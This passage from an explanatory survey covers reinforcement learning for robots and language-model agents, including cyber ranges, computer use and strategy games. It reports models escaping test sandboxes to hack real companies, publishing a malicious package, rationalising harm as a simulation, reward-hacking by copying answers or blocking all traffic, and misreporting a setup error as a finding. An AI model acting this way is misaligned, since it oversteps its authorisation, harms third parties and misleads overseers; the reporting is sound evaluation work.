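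The researchers can then repeat steps 2 to 5 with the improved model. The reward needs no knowledge of laundry or coffee:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success} \\ -C & \text{at the end of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

With a large $C$, the robot does best by succeeding, and by succeeding quickly.

Amin and colleagues also tried PPO on the same recordings, but the robot trained this way folded far fewer shirts per hour. PPO needs fresh data, as OpenAI found with Dota 2, and a robot can't supply it fast enough. PPO also needs the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for the kind of network that generates the robot's movements.

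Amin and colleagues measured both the success rate and the throughput, meaning how many tasks the robot completes per hour. The gains are relative to the same model before it practised on the robot:

| Task | Time limit | Success after practice | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | over 90% | up 50% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | under 90% | more than doubled |
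| Make a double espresso | 200 s | over 90% | more than doubled |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 s | about 90% | doubled |

Failures fell by about half on the shirt and espresso tasks. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours in a row and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

This took little practice. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made a total of 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without any corrections. At the maximum of 200 seconds per attempt, that is 33 hours, less than the 36 hours of play in a single training update for the Dota 2 agent. The boxes took 960 attempts per round, and throughput dropped after the first round before it doubled. But the robots had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, whereas a Dota 2 agent starts from random actions.

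RL can also fix a specific recurring mistake. In another test, an attempt counted as a success only if the shirt ended up with its collar facing up, and the researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the original model fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

People still had to judge the attempts, step in, and put the shirts and boxes back for the next one. In cart-pole, the "reset" command does that last step instantly. Amin and colleagues also say that the robot explores little. It mostly tries small variations of what it can already do, so this method works only if the demonstrations have brought it close to success.

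### The last millimetre

Many robots get a plug to the socket and then fail to push it in. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, in *RL Token*, published by Physical Intelligence in March 2026, train only this final part of a task. They leave the large model unchanged and compress what it has extracted from the images into one short vector. A small policy receives this vector along with the movement $\tilde a$ that the large model suggests, and learns a better movement $a$ by maximising

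$$Q(x, a) - \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

$Q$ is the critic's estimate of how likely the movement is to lead to success, given the vector and the robot's position, $x$. The second term penalises large departures from the suggestion, much as AlphaStar's training penalised departures from human play. This penalty keeps the robot from trying thousands of useless movements, which would take time and cause wear.

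The trained networks are small, so the robots can learn while they work, in minutes to a few hours. On a difficult screw-insertion task, the success rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The robots also became up to three times as fast at the hardest part of a task, and on some tasks they were faster than people operating the same robots by remote control. But each small network can do only one task.

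A month later, the company showed that one general model can learn the skills of such specialists. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model trained partly on recordings of the RL-trained robots, labeled for speed and quality. The model folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes at least as well as the specialists. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. Its success rate matched that of experienced human operators using the arms for the first time.

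The model performs less well with unfamiliar appliances. When researchers told it to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when someone talked it through each step. The researchers could then use those instructions to train the part of the system that plans the steps, after which the robot did the task without that help.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

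A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after an action. A robot's world model might predict the next camera images. An agent can then practise on these predictions, so nobody has to write equations for how a towel crumples. Du and Kiekintveld's network defender learned this way. Swift's corrected simulator used the same idea on a small scale, since only its errors were modelled from recordings.

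*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports results on a real robot arm. A model that had only imitated people succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts, averaged over four tasks. After RL with feedback from a world model, it succeeded in 75 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. Success rose from 22 to 68 per cent on a task with a laptop and from 33 to 83 per cent on one with a cup. But in Push-T, where the robot has to slide a T-shaped block into place, the model still failed more than half the time.

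An agent can also learn to exploit a world model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright, training reinforces a movement that would knock over a real cup. The offline StarCraft agents had a similar problem with actions that no player in their recordings had tried. The remedy is slow testing on the real robot, so a world model reduces the need for real practice but doesn't remove it. π0.7 uses its world model more cautiously, to guide the robot with a generated image of how the scene should look after the next step.

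### Unfamiliar homes and workplaces

*TurboVLA* (2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 attempts (97.6 per cent) on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks. Real homes are much harder. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026). Its humanoid robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds without any training in those homes.

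*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56 per cent of the trials. A trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. The same robots completed 9 per cent when their model hadn't first learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. A Chinese article on the test, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), adds that there were 420 trials and that performance improved predictably with more data, as it does for language models.

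Robots do better where the workplace stays the same. Physical Intelligence (2026) published reports from two companies that use its π0.6 model. Ultra's robots pack customers' orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, with people taking over remotely for the rest. If that is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. People had to intervene half as often when the model's general training included recordings from Weave's own robots. Both companies adapted the model by imitation rather than RL, so trial and error isn't the only way to make a robot useful.

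Another approach leaves the decisions to a general language model that can process images. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a humanoid robot with ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In an unfamiliar kitchen and without further training, the robot collected coffee bags and threw away cartons that had gone bad. The language model handles open-ended decisions, such as what counts as rubbish, while the skills handle balance and contact.

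Good judgement in text doesn't always carry over to a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on everyday situations. The models almost always behaved safely when they only read a description. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

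### Will more data be enough?

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence expect more varied data and larger models to improve robots as they improved language models, according to *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast page from Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. Figure's jump from 9 to 56 per cent and π0.7's ability to fold shirts with unfamiliar arms support this view. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also report that Astra, which wasn't built for robots, has beaten the best VLAs at handling objects.

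Robots have nothing like the internet's supply of text to learn from. Forecasts of household robots also have a poor record. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst thought the real market was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) argues that doing the laundry is a better test of a robot than athletics. A DeepMind model that can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips still usually failed to screw in a light bulb.

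The evidence that scale helps is strongest for handling new rooms, objects and robots. It is weaker for tasks that need precise contact, such as inserting screws, where the improvement came from hours of practice at that task. π0.7 shows that a general model can learn from such practice, but does not yet show that it can do equally precise work that no robot has practised.

Reliability may take longest to achieve. If each round of improvement halved the failures, as practice did for π∗0.6 on its hardest tasks, a robot that fails 44 per cent of the time would need six rounds to get below 1 per cent. Even then, a household that gave it ten jobs a day would see about two failures a month. Each round would also take longer than the last, because the robot learns what to correct from its failures, and these would become rarer. At a failure rate of 1 per cent and 200 seconds per attempt, one robot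 would work for more than five hours, on average, before making a mistake.

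## Language models that act through a command line or a screen

A defender in the second CAGE challenge can't install a security update because that action isn't on its list. An agent built on a large language model writes text instead of choosing from a list, and another program passes the text to a command line, a web browser or anything else that accepts instructions. If the computer has a command for installing updates, the agent can use it without anyone changing the agent's neural network.

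### One output for every kind of action

A language model continues a text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a symbol, and the model picks it from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 tokens or more. If an action $a$ consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_K$, its probability after the history $h$ is

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi(y_k \mid h, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

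AlphaStar and language models both build an action one part at a time, choosing each part based on the earlier ones. AlphaStar has a separate output head for each part of an order, while a language model uses the same head for every token. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{100}$ different strings, but the network needs only 100,000 outputs.

The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program has to carry out what the text describes. It runs this loop:

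1. The program gives the model the task, along with all earlier actions and their results.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and then an action in an agreed format. The action may be a command, a piece of code, a click at certain screen coordinates, or a call to a tool such as a search engine.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the history, as text or as a picture of the screen.
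4. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

OpenAI had to enlarge its Dota 2 agent's network to let it make a few more decisions, but a language-model agent can often use a new tool after reading a paragraph about what the tool does and how to call it. It can also work without an action mask, because if it misspells an option, the computer returns an error message and the agent can correct the command on its next turn. But the computer only rejects commands it can't carry out, so a valid command can still delete the wrong folder.

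In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) contrast language-model agents with RL-trained network defenders. They argue that the defenders' short lists of abstract actions don't transfer to production infrastructure. However, Nyberg and colleagues did transfer RL-trained agents to running virtual machines, though only with two commands.

### Human text in place of blind exploration

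An untrained network that drew tokens at random would produce a particular five-token command about once in $10^{25}$ attempts. But developers first train the model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including manuals, program code and forum posts about things that went wrong. By the time the model starts acting, it assigns most of the probability to commands that a person might type.

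AlphaStar got a similar start from human replays, which were recordings of the same game it would play. Little of a language model's training data consists of such recordings. The model may learn what a command does from a manual and why it failed for someone from a forum post, and it has to turn these descriptions into actions in a situation that nobody has described. However, its knowledge covers far more than one game, though some of it will be out of date, for instance when an update has removed an option that older manuals still list.

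### Training on tasks that a program can check

RL can then improve the agent through practice, much as it did in the games. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program:

1. **Package the task.** Developers put the faulty program, some tools and a written instruction into a container. They also write an automatic check, in this case a set of tests that the agent can't see.
2. **Make many attempts.** The training system starts, say, eight copies of the container, and the model works in each of them. It samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ.
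3. **Check the results.** An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't.
4. **Compare the attempts.** Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group.
5. **Update the model.** Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely.
6. **Reset.** The system deletes the containers and starts new ones.

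For $n$ attempts with rewards $r_1$ to $r_n$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each of those two has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The group's average replaces the critic used in AlphaStar. It is a crude substitute because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training on a successful attempt that contains a long detour makes the detour more likely too.

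When all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this probability is 99 per cent when $p$ is one half and 8 per cent when $p$ is one in a hundred. For an agent that types random tokens, it is almost zero. This kind of training therefore depends on the model having learned enough from human text to succeed sometimes, just as Physical Intelligence's robots needed demonstrations before they could learn from their own attempts.

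Someone also has to supply the tasks, and a task that nobody can solve is useless for training. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to guarantee solvable tasks. It describes a system that automatically combines known software vulnerabilities into small networks for an agent to break into. In a sample of 200 networks, 190 started up properly, but the system could carry out a complete attack in only 120, even with instructions for each vulnerability. Checking only that the machines were running would have let through 70 tasks that may not be solvable.

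The researchers collected 5,541 recorded attempts from the networks that passed, and a hidden check labelled each with how far it got. They suggest training future agents on these recordings but haven't tried it. The labels could help with the hardest version of the task, in which the agent gets only an entry address and a goal. The best model they tested finished 15 per cent of attempts at this version and got partway in another 31 per cent. A reward for partial progress would therefore credit many more attempts than a reward for finishing, but someone would have to define progress, as OpenAI did for Dota 2.

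The training system can copy and reset a container as it can a game, and the check provides a score. The software inside stays at one version, so the rules don't change, and failure is harmless as long as nothing escapes the container. But the container lacks the people who would use the software, and it is slower than a game. A typical attempt by the best model on one of Jiang and colleagues' networks took 45 minutes.

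The check measures only what its designers thought to measure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had a team of agents search a practice network for 27 hidden pieces of text, called flags. The agents returned 19, but they had looked up solutions published online, and the researchers could confirm only 14 as the agents' own work. A program that compares flags with an answer key would have counted all 19.

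### Attacks on practice networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges to measure how far an agent can get without human help. An attack on its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and leads through about 20 computers in four parts of a company network. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

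Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Soon afterwards, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that version was also the first to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, 6 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 30 to 80 per cent, but going from no completed ranges to two within months is a large change.

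The ranges are easier to attack than real networks. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI's robot hand failed as soon as it dropped the cube, whereas an agent in "The Last Ones" can usually retry a failed step until it reaches its limit of 100 million tokens. AISI found that the strongest models would probably get further with a higher limit.

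GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the number of completed steps whether a stalled model lacks the skill for one difficult step or loses track of a long plan.

Jiang and colleagues' networks make it easier to separate the causes. Each has three machines that the agent must break into in order, and the researchers built every network in four sizes, from about 7 visible computers to about 50, without changing the route. They gave four models one hour per attempt. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models had detailed information about their targets:

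| Model | First machine | All three | All three, 7 computers | All three, 50 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 74% | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63% | 41% | 46% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58% | 36% | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44% | 24% | 29% | 19% |

Jiang and colleagues stress that many agents get into the first machine and then fail to finish, but the later machines don't seem to be harder. Kimi-K3 took the first machine in 74 per cent of attempts. Once it had done so, it took the second 87 per cent of the time, and after the second it took the third 87 per cent of the time. The later rates are higher partly because attempts that get past the first machine are more often on easier networks. Still, the decline in the share of attempts that reach each machine seems to come simply from having to succeed several times in a row.

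The larger networks have seven times as many computers that the agent could target with a command. This lowered the success rate by only about 10 percentage points, although Kimi-K3 used 70 per cent more tool calls. Part of the drop may come from the time limit, since Kimi-K3's typical attempt on the largest networks took 57 of the 60 minutes allowed.

Giving the agent more information made a much greater difference. With only an entry address and a goal, Kimi-K3 finished 15 per cent of the attempts. A map of the network raised this to 20 per cent. When the researchers also told it which services to target, which publicly known vulnerabilities they had and what credentials it would need, it finished 56 per cent. The agent had the same command line in all three cases. Jiang and colleagues point out that the models may have remembered these vulnerabilities from their training text, so the names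 alone could have helped them recall details that the instructions left out.

### Adding an active defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put language-model agents on both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two networks for an hour each, first with nobody defending them and then against different arrangements of defending agents. The defenders knew the networks' layout and had administrators' passwords. These are the flags that the attacker captured when Opus 4.6 was also defending:

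| Defence | 6 computers | 30 computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all computers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The single agent controlling all 30 computers cost $1.31 in model fees. A smaller model, alias2-mini, stopped as many attacks, although it had captured no flags when the researchers used it as an attacker on the same platform.

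In the larger network, the defenders got their perfect scores by blocking traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. The experiment scored them only on captured flags, so cutting off the whole company didn't lower their scores. CSET had warned that RL-trained defenders might do the same. Designers still have to decide how heavily to penalize disruption when they give an agent a command line instead of a short list of actions.

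The same researchers used two exercises from a company that supplies ranges to armed forces and governments. In one, which imitates a technology firm's network, the defending Opus 4.6 reduced the number of captured computers by 45 per cent and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed. In the other, the attacker went from capturing all 16 computers to capturing none. In the first exercise, the smaller model locked itself out and left stolen passwords unchanged, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defence. Most of the researchers work for companies whose products were part of these tests, and the defenders had a 30-minute head start, so independent trials would be valuable. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends including active defenders in such evaluations.

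RAND's tests also illustrate why resets matter. One model used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target systems, which saved time and money. On a real network, such leftovers stay in place between attacks unless the defenders find them.

### Tests that reached real companies

All these results assume that the practice network is separate from the rest of the world. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

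Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026. In every case, the model was instructed to find a flag on a fictional company's computer and told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

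Two other companies had similar incidents with the same outside tester, Irregular. Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a security weakness at another company, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). The fictional target in that exercise had the same name as a real company. Gemini stopped when it identified the systems as real.

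An order in StarCraft II can only refer to units and places in the game, so AlphaStar could not connect to another company's computer. A command line has no such limit. The same command can reach a practice server or a real one, depending on how someone has set up the network. The set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and the reward $r$ for finding the flag were what the testers intended. Only $P$, which determines what follows an action, differed from what they intended, and the instructions described it wrongly. In OpenAI's case, the test had been isolated, but the isolation was itself software that the models could act on, and they found a way through it.

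Deleting the container afterwards doesn't undo such actions either. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection that most Python software comes from. Within about an hour, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get into its database.

### What the models made of the evidence

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, noting that Claude had been misinformed and that realistic details are normal in such exercises. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued the task even where this could cause harm.

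The case for the second view rests mainly on experiments with the recorded runs. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding history were much more likely to judge it real.

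The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. An internal research model worked out that it had reached a real company and stopped without prompting. It may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

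An agent that has practised in thousands of sealed containers might learn to treat every task as an exercise. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its RL training runs, but the rate didn't rise during training, which counts against this explanation. The company couldn't identify a single cause, but adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem.

Such behaviour was rare. The first three incidents involved about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, and a wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as severe. Several AI companies were involved, but one tester's setup connected most of them, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems that the behaviour is common. However, the behaviour can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI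 deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions online.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The two newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these figures imply for a real network. A better simulator may not resolve this uncertainty, since the question is how the agent behaves outside a simulation.

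### Working with a mouse and keyboard

Many programs have no command line, so an agent has to use them as a person would. The model receives a picture of the screen and writes instructions such as where to click or what to type. OpenAI's *Universe* offered this kind of interface in 2016, but agents at the time had to learn what a button or a menu was for with very little prior knowledge.

Language models start with that knowledge, and they now do much better through essentially the same interface. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Both times are estimates from simulations. OpenAI suggests using Astra to fill in online forms, update customer records and test websites.

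The consequences of a success rate of about 73 per cent depend on the job. On a benchmark, a mistake only counts as a failed task, but an agent that sends a form to the wrong customer may not be able to take it back. The user would have to check the agent's work, which can be extensive after a 40-minute task.

### Work without an automatic score

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. For the October 2026 version, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6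 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

That doesn't mean the models can do two-thirds of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. An automatic check could confirm that the experiment ran and produced a report, but someone had to understand the experiment to notice that its main result came from a mistake in the setup.

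Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on its index of AI benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two have similar scores on the index.

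The October models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to learn from, it crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart. This is what we would expect if RL works best where a program can check the answer, but it isn't proof, because models can also learn from more written material about programming than about one organisation's taste in graphics.

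Human graders can provide a reward where no program can, but they are slow. If grading one attempt takes half an hour, grading eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Physical Intelligence's robots could learn from people's verdicts because a few hundred attempts were enough and people can easily see whether a shirt is folded. A language model could grade much faster, but Hong found that the models rated their own output above better work by people. An agent trained on such grades would learn to repeat the faults the grader missed.

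Some work moves from one category to the other. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A basic chart is also one of the easier things on Epoch's list to check.

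## How language models play StarCraft and other unfamiliar games

Language models have taken over whole practice networks through a command line. StarCraft II looks easier in several ways, because Blizzard's API lists every unit, the rules stay the same, and the game determines who has won. But a convenient interface is not enough for a model that can operate real computers to play StarCraft II well.

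### Turning a battle into text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, describe a way to connect a language model to the full game. The model receives a text that lists the player's money, units and buildings, and every visible enemy. One entry might describe unit 434, a Protoss soldier called a Stalker, with its position, its health and what it is doing. The model answers in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily:

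`{"action": "ATTACK_ATTACK", "units": [434], "target_unit": 249}`

This order sends the Stalker to attack the enemy's main building, number 249. It has a type, a list of units and a target, like AlphaStar's orders.

Language models have trouble working out from coordinates which units are close together, so the text lists each unit after its nearest neighbour. All the workers mining share a single entry, which keeps the text short.

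A planner writes commands such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor turns them into JSON. Verifiers check both, for example for whether the player can afford the building, and send mistakes back for correction. Shen and colleagues tested these parts with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, against "very hard", the strongest computer opponent that doesn't cheat:

| Version | Games won |
|---|---|
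| Executor alone | 2% |
| With planner | 37% |
| With verifiers | 40% |
| With both | 55% |

All four versions used the same language model, so the software around it made most of the difference. But even the full version produced valid orders only 48 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues then trained the model on actions from won games, keeping only those that benefited the player's economy and army over the next 30 seconds. Valid orders rose to 85 per cent and wins to 73 per cent.

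A verifier that rejects impossible orders can still let through bad ones. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by training a world model of the game. An agent that used the model's predictions to improve its decisions increased its win rate by 30, 15 and 30 per cent against the three strongest opponents that don't cheat.

### A slow planner and a fast chooser

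StarCraft II normally keeps running while a player thinks. A large language model may need half a minute to make a plan, enough time for AlphaStar to make about 75 decisions. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. About once a minute, GPT-6 Astra sets goals for the economy and the army. JEV, a much faster model that can only pick options from a list, chooses the individual commands. Ordinary code prepares the list and handles details such as where to place a building.

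In one of its wins, the system built a second base and attacked like this:

1. After a minute and a half, the planner asked for a second base once the player had about 19 workers.
2. The code blocked less important purchases until the player had saved 400 minerals, the price of a base.
3. The option to build a base then appeared in JEV's list, and JEV chose it within 0.4 seconds.
4. Six minutes into the plan for a larger economy, the planner called for an attack. About a second later, the code sent attack orders to 24 units.

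JEV-Star played Protoss against Zerg on a single map. Level 7 in this table is the "very hard" opponent, and level 8 has an unfair advantage in what it can see:

| Opponent | Result | Game time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | Won | 13:28 | $4.52 |
| Level 6 | Won | 10:49 | $3.01 |
| Level 7 | Won | 12:48 | $2.83 |
| Level 7 | Won | 15:55 | $4.48 |
| Level 8 | Lost | 10:14 | $3.01 |

The median response time in the four wins was 0.42 seconds for JEV and 27.6 seconds for the planner. The planner accounted for $3.56 of the average cost of $3.71. Excluding decisions to wait, JEV gave only about 17 commands a minute, though a single command could move the whole army.

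Without the planner, JEV failed to beat a level 2 opponent in 20 minutes. It kept buying cheap things and never had more than 335 minerals. The option to build a second base, which the player needed to save for, never appeared because a filter meant to remove impossible actions hid everything the player couldn't yet afford. The planner's goals solved this problem, but Ma and colleagues had also improved other parts of the system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the planner's effect.

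JEV-Star is much worse at directing individual units. It won only 7 of 105 small battles. Delay can't be the reason, because these battles paused until JEV had chosen an action for every unit. Many units stood still when they should have moved. In 930 cases, a unit could have stepped away from nearby enemies while its weapon recharged. Units did so in 63 of those cases and usually kept attacking instead.

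### Games that wait for the model

*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) removed the time pressure from complete games. It used Beyond All Reason, a war game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II, and paused the game after each minute of play while the model thought. The model receives text and pictures of the map, and gives orders to groups of units. It can also prepare follow-up orders that take effect when certain conditions are met.

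People played through the same interface. These are their win rates and those of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the eight models tested, with computer opponents in every match:

| Match | Model, easiest level | Model, hardest level | People, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Two against two | 83% | 20% | 100% |
| Three against four | 17% | 0% | 80% |
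| Four players, no teams | 20% | 0% | 70% |

The model did much worse than people, and neither a bad interface nor a lack of time to think can explain why. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the best models may be closer to human players.

*TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small strategy game designed for language models, with an economy, three basic kinds of soldier and hidden areas of the map. Thinking time doesn't count in the game. Eighteen models played 900 games against each other. Astra won 96 of its 100 games, while Claude Haiku 4.5 won 4.

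Artiles and colleagues also gave nine of the models 200 questions about situations in the game. All nine, including Astra and Haiku 4.5, answered at least 96 per cent correctly. The models could read the interface almost equally well but differed greatly in how well they used the information.

Haiku 4.5 improved considerably without any change to its weights. It played four simple scripted opponents, and after each round another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the game records and wrote a handbook of up to eight pieces of advice. After 12 rounds, or 48 games, Haiku 4.5 won 55 per cent of its games against Claude Sonnet 5, which had won all ten of their games in the tournament. A handbook that Sol wrote from the rules alone didn't help Haiku 4.5 win any games.

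The useful handbooks gave Haiku 4.5 one specific plan to follow, with a set number of workers and an early barracks. This plan was enough to beat Sonnet 5, but Claude Opus 5 adapted to its opponent and never lost to Haiku 4.5.

### Writing a program that plays

A language model can avoid delays during a game by writing a program beforehand to play it. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, its raw interface and an empty file. The agents could play practice games and revise their programs until they decided to stop. Huang and Xiao then tested each finished program, without any help from the language model, on 16 games with new maps or starting conditions.

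They did this with StarCraft II and with Freeciv, a free version of Civilization, in which players build up an empire turn by turn. The Civilization programs had to win by conquest. Astra had three sessions for each opponent:

| Opponent | Claude Fable 5, average | GPT-6 Astra, wins out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, "Elite" | 59% | 12, 16, 16 |
| StarCraft II, strongest cheating AI | 0% | 16, 5, 12 |
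| Civilization, one normal opponent | 4.7% | 16, 16, 16 |

The agents improved their programs by investigating what went wrong. One StarCraft II program won a practice game just before the time limit. The agent added measurements, reran the game and found that the army was wandering because the program had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. The agent then added a systematic search of the map, and the new version won the same game in a third of the time.

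Practice made a large difference. Huang and Xiao tested this with a dungeon game they had never published, so no model could have read about it. Agents that could play the game while writing their programs did 10 to 78 percentage points better than agents that could not. Both groups had the same description of the interface, but only the first group could restart the game and see what had gone wrong.

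Practice didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol spent about 190 hours on one Civilization program, which lost or failed to finish all 16 test games. A program's results could also depend heavily on which opponent it had practised against. Astra's programs that practised against "Elite" won at most one game in six against a stronger opponent, while its best program that practised against the strongest cheating AI won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels.

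### Still no match for AlphaStar

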